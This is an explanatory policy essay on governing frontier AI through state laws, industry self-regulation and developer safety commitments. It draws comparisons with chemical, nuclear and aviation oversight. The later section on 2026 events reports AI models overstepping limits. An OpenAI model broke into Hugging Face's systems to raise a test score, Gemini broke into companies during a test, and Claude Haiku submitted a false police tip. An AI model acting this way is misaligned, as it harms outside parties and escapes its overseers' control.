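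California pulled car emissions standards upwards because its market was too large for any major manufacturer to ignore and because the state had the technical expertise to regulate well. The California Air Resources Board has its own laboratories and a large specialist staff. In 2015 its engineers helped to expose Volkswagen, which had programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during official tests than on the road.

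But in recent decades, California's waivers have depended on who was president. George W. Bush's administration refused a waiver for greenhouse gas standards, and Barack Obama's granted it. The Trump administration took back federal control in 2019, and the Biden administration reversed this in 2022 (Wilke, Syunyaev and Ting, 2025, *Decentralization and ideology*). In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions in which Congress cancelled three newer waivers, including one for a plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued.

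Some companies followed California even without federal backing. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed to a compromise with the state stricter than the Trump administration wanted, while General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court.

Wilke and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why a president might give states power. A president who expects to lose the next election can leave decisions to friendly states, which will continue the policy after a rival takes office. This doesn't work if the rival can simply take the power back. In the model, a president gives up control of every state only when re-election is unlikely, the parties are far apart and the arrangement is hard to undo. The car standards depended on a waiver, which is easy to undo because each administration can withdraw it. California's AI law needs no waiver, so it is safer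 from a hostile president, but no safer from a hostile Congress.

The comparison with cars also depends on whether a company can make a separate version for one state. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that companies apply one market's strict rules everywhere only when separate versions would cost too much. A developer can cheaply switch off a chatbot feature for users in California, so a state rule about features may not change the product elsewhere. But it cannot test a model during training for Californians only. The car precedent therefore applies well to rules on testing and safety frameworks but poorly to rules about what a finished product may do.

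A car regulator could also measure exhaust in a laboratory and know whether a car had passed. No comparable test exists for the safety of an AI model, so a developer could adopt California's rules everywhere and still test its models badly.

### What New York and Illinois copied

New York took a milder approach when it brought its frontier AI law into line with California's. In June 2025, bills in New York and Illinois would both have required annual outside audits, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). New York's final law has no such requirement.

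The law professor William Magnuson predicted something like this in *The Race to the Middle*. He argues that states tend to converge on mainstream rules because companies want rules they already know, laws work better when they fit together, and an unusual law is more likely to provoke federal intervention. All three reasons could apply to New York. Bommasani and colleagues had urged states to harmonize their laws to spare developers unnecessary work, and Governor Hochul agreed to follow California the same month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The timing alone does not show that Hochul was responding to the order.

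Illinois kept its audits, so the states did not all adopt the same rules. California's governor has since recommended independent testing as well. So far, the states share a common minimum that individual states then exceed. With only three laws, each less than two years old, it is too early to say whether other states will follow Illinois as they followed California.

### Enforcement and staff

Similar laws can lead to very different oversight, as the bank ratings show. California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. This may mean that developers are complying, that the state is not checking or that it is still investigating. New York's law is not yet in force. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, which shows that states are willing to take on a large developer. However, their lawsuits relied on consumer protection laws, so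 they do not show that states can judge a safety framework.

Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report, so outsiders will learn how many incidents there were but not which company had them.

There seems to be no published comparison of the staff who will enforce the three laws. The nearest evidence is *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), a study of the reports of 18 state committees on AI. Such committees exist partly because state policymakers often lack technical expertise and resources. In their reports, the committees stressed AI's benefits more than its risks and usually discussed the risks only briefly. But they were advisory and looked at AI in general, and an enforcement office can hire people with skills the committees lacked.

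A state would not need many people to oversee frontier AI, because only about five companies train frontier models. By comparison, American Banker counted more than 4,000 state-chartered banks under the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation alone. Finding staff who are good enough is difficult because developers can pay them far more. If California, New York and Illinois each hired ten specialists, thirty people would be checking the same five companies, and the states would be competing for staff with one another and with the federal testing centre.

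In the 1990s, federal banking agencies agreed to rely on a state's bank examinations only after considering the state department's budget, the quality of its reports and whether the bank supervisors' association had accredited it. States could use similar criteria to decide when to rely on one another's AI audits. This would require fewer staff, but every state that relied on an audit would repeat any mistakes in it.

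### What different rules cost

People who want a single national rulebook often describe the harm of a patchwork without measuring it. At an event in Washington in May 2026, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time, and Andy Jung of TechFreedom, another group that favours light regulation, said that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits. Neither estimated the harm in Broadband Breakfast's account of the event, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

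Existing cost estimates, such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association's $600 billion, cover much more than frontier safety. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated that separate privacy laws in all fifty states could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. That estimate assumed the laws would apply to businesses of many sizes, far more businesses than the three frontier safety laws cover.

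The cost of complying with state laws depends on how many states legislate and how closely they copy one another. As a rough estimate, suppose each state's law requires Larkfield to employ 20 lawyers and engineers at $500,000 a year each, or $10 million in all. Three laws would cost at most $30 million a year, and less if the same people can do the work for several states. Fifty laws with no overlap would cost $500 million a year, a serious expense even for a large developer. New York kept the total down by following California.

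If one state held up a release for three months and Larkfield lost $50 million in sales, the delay would cost the company more than a year of compliance with all three laws. The existing state laws do not let officials delay a release. Cost is therefore a weak argument against state rules on reporting and publication, but a much stronger one against giving several states the power to approve or halt the same model.

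## Whether oversight inside companies holds under pressure

California's SB 53 requires developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves, and most of the federal bills would add outside checks to tests developers already run. Even under a strict law, much would depend on people inside a company doing careful work while under pressure from deadlines or competitors. AI developers have been making safety promises for only a few years, but governments have relied on companies to check themselves in other dangerous industries for decades.

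### Chemical plants, reactors and aircraft

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to join. It included more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets for cutting pollution and reported their own progress. No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", as King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

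King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked using the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but neither analysis gave any sign that membership helped.

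The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully point to progress. But the rest of the industry improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that membership could make it harder for outsiders to tell a careless company from a careful one. Their data cover only emissions, so members may have improved in other ways, such as emergency planning. An industry representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme included outside verification.

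American nuclear operators did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts to inspect each plant and rates it. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the institute presented the ratings to a meeting of the companies' chief executives, embarrassing the head of a badly run plant in front of the others. A poor rating could also raise a plant's insurance premiums. If an accident causes more damage than a plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes all the operators contribute, at present more than $150 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a financial interest in how the others run their plants.

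INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees credits INPO with making reactors much safer, but all the operators joined, so there were no non-members for comparison. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, which must account for some of the improvement.

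Boeing's own employees did much of the government's checking of the 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers appoint staff to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus was already selling a more efficient rival, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training. A new flight control system on the MAX could push the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. It did so on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

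*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a US House of Representatives committee, found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's MCAS flight-control system activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39 percent of such employees said they had experienced undue pressure.

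The FAA also made mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did.

| | Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | INPO | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the checking | Each company checked itself | Inspectors from the institute and other operators | Boeing employees acting for the FAA |
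| Penalty for a bad result | Expulsion, never used | Higher premiums, or a report to the regulator | FAA could refuse approval |
| Who paid for one company's failure | Mostly that company, though all lost reputation | All operators shared large damages | Mostly Boeing, while Airbus could gain |
| Could a regulator check | Not whether members followed the codes | Yes, with its own inspectors | Yes, but it lacked vital information |

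The FAA had more formal power over Boeing than INPO had over the nuclear operators, since it could ground a plane. But it did not know enough to use that power before the first crash and did not use it soon enough afterwards. INPO's own penalties were weaker, but it had independent inspectors, members who would all suffer from an accident, and a regulator that would act on its findings.

Few companies build frontier AI, which should make it easier to organize an institute like INPO. But the nuclear operators of the 1980s mostly sold electricity in protected local markets, so a utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no law makes them share the cost of a disaster. King and Lenox add that competition law often limits how far members of an industry can punish one another. The Frontier Model Forum, through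 which signatories of the White House accord plan to coordinate, could face the same problem if it tried to penalize a member for releasing a model too soon.

### How well AI developers have kept their promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent. On protecting weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

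A company may have good security and say little about it, so a score of zero does not mean its models were easy to steal. But the public could not tell a careful company that kept quiet from a careless one, much as people living near chemical plants could not tell which members of Responsible Care were following its safety practices.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and a few more joined later. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, when the nonprofit SaferAI assessed them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The assessment used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

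These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company with a modest framework might follow it more faithfully than one with an ambitious one. Low scores are also unsurprising when a young industry is judged by the standards of much older ones. There have been clearer lapses, though. xAI published only a draft framework by the February deadline, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later, which led 60 British politicians to accuse it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and it had described the March release as experimental.

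Rost compares six ways of governing AI and calls voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories the weakest design. But he includes them because they are the arrangement in use for the most capable models.

### Commitments that developers loosened

Safety frameworks matter most when following them could hurt a company's business. In an early test in February 2025, safety staff at Anthropic warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of more than $61 billion. Chief executive Dario Amodei held the model back for almost a week of tests, which showed it was less dangerous than feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg. Amodei called the decision painful. The delay is good evidence that an internal policy can hold under some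 commercial pressure, but it lasted only days.

Since then, the largest developers have made several of their promises weaker or more conditional:

| Framework | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | The level of risk would already have changed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is no longer among the severe risks that the framework tracks | Other company policies deal with it |
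| Anthropic, February 2026 | It no longer promises to stop training more capable models until its safeguards are adequate | Stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace |

OpenAI set conditions for using its new exception. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce that it is lowering its safeguards, and it must keep them stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit the damage, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

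Anthropic's change was larger because a promise to stop had been central to its original policy. Under the new policy, it would still consider a delay if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that a commitment to stop made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The company may well be right that the world would be no safer if it fell behind. But by that reasoning, a promise to stop applies least when several companies are close together, which is when each has the strongest reason to hurry.

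Some revisions made frameworks stricter. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added to its framework the risks from models that manipulate people or resist being shut down. Anthropic's 2026 policy introduced regular reports on its models' risks. Timing can still make a small revision look suspicious. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard it was about to apply for the first time, so that the standard no longer covered theft by the most sophisticated insiders.

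SB 53, a Californian law, now prevents some kinds of backsliding by requiring developers to follow a published framework. But Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law, as Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He takes this as a sign that a company can give the government one version and use another for its real decisions. Anthropic's voluntary policy is public, so the company is not hiding the second version, but a developer can still put its most ambitious promises in a document that is harder to enforce.

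### The events of late 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU reports in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Staff objections can therefore stop a release, at least for a time.

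Anthropic went further by delaying its next model as a precaution. Amodei (2026) announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if progress on safety was too slow.

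Six weeks is a long time in this industry. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei argued American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If METR is right, the models now improve about as much at these tasks in six weeks as they did in twelve a year earlier.

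But the delay may barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

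The forecasters expect more from a second measure, Anthropic's experimental plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay AI that far surpasses humans by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates roughly agree, but both use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up research, so they could share mistakes.

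These forecasts measure only the time gained. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Better protection against theft could matter more than gaining two or three days.

Outsiders have little way to check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The post still accepts that the company delayed something, because the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law therefore gives people a better reason to believe the announcement than anything in Amodei's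 essay does, but it does not oblige Anthropic to wait until January.

Anthropic's record on reporting incidents is weaker. In July, during the company's testing or use, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Fortune* (October 2026). Anthropic described the incident in a wider review of its models' unintended actions, called the overall impact minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

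Other developers have also been slow to disclose incidents. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Hugging Face had detected an intruder a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible.

Legal deadlines would fix only part of this problem. The EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Such deadlines normally begin when the company learns of the incident, so a developer that takes two months to notice what its model did can still report it on time. The false tip would probably not have counted as a critical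 safety incident under California's law, since nobody was hurt. Regulators would need access to a company's logs, or a rule about how closely it must monitor its models, to find such incidents sooner.

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These employees are among the people best placed to judge the companies' precautions. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe.

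Anonymous employees may not be typical, and their worries do not prove that the models are dangerous. Boeing's managers could have said the same about the 39 percent of staff who reported undue pressure. For a regulator, the important question is whether such employees can take their concerns to someone outside the company who has the power to investigate.

### What a developer can promise while its rivals continue

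In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

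Larkfield, the invented developer, illustrates how long a company might keep a promise to wait under that pressure. Waiting three months while its rivals continue would cost it $350 million, or about $27 million a week. Suppose breaking a public promise to wait would cost it $100 million because some customers and researchers would leave. Larkfield would then keep a promise to wait three weeks, but not four. If outsiders had only an even chance of discovering the breach, it would wait less than two weeks.

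Reputation can therefore support short delays, and longer ones when a broken promise is easy to see. Larkfield can credibly promise to publish its test results or let evaluators into the building, because outsiders would notice if it didn't. A promise not to use a new model for capabilities research is harder to believe. Larkfield's own managers would decide which projects counted as safety work, and a wrong decision could look like an honest disagreement.

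A promise to wait if everyone else waits would cost Larkfield less, but Larkfield could still gain $350 million by secretly breaking it. Amodei told Good Morning America that a pause would need to be verifiable and agreed to by all the relevant developers, including geopolitical adversaries.

The limit also has to be something a checker can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to train models that predict text better than the limit allows until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that a developer could deliberately make a very capable model score badly on this measure.

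The power to block a model would deter cheating better than a fine. Suppose Larkfield's next model costs $1 billion to train, and a regulator that catches the company cheating can keep the model off the market and out of the company's own research. Larkfield would then risk $1 billion to gain $350 million, so it would be better off waiting if the chance of getting caught were above about 26 percent. Inspectors with access to its computing records could probably catch a large training run more often than that, because such a run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks. They would have more trouble spotting a model that a few researchers were using too early.

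Amodei now asks for much of this. He wanted mandatory tests as early as 2024, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). In June 2026 he pointed to the FAA as a model for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous systems, as The Decoder reports in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November he argued that self-regulation was not enough because a single company that did not comply could endanger the public. The Boeing case suggests that, besides legal powers, such an agency would need inspectors who do not work for the company, company employees who must report dangerous test results to the agency, and leaders willing to withdraw a model already in use.

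An American agency with all of these could assure Larkfield that its domestic rivals were waiting too, but not that Chinese developers were. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, but these are voluntary, and DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities without publishing the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. Amodei thinks American developers are far enough ahead to accept some delay. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. On either view, a developer can promise on its own to wait for weeks, and perhaps for months under a national regulator, but a promise to wait for years would need inspectors in both countries.
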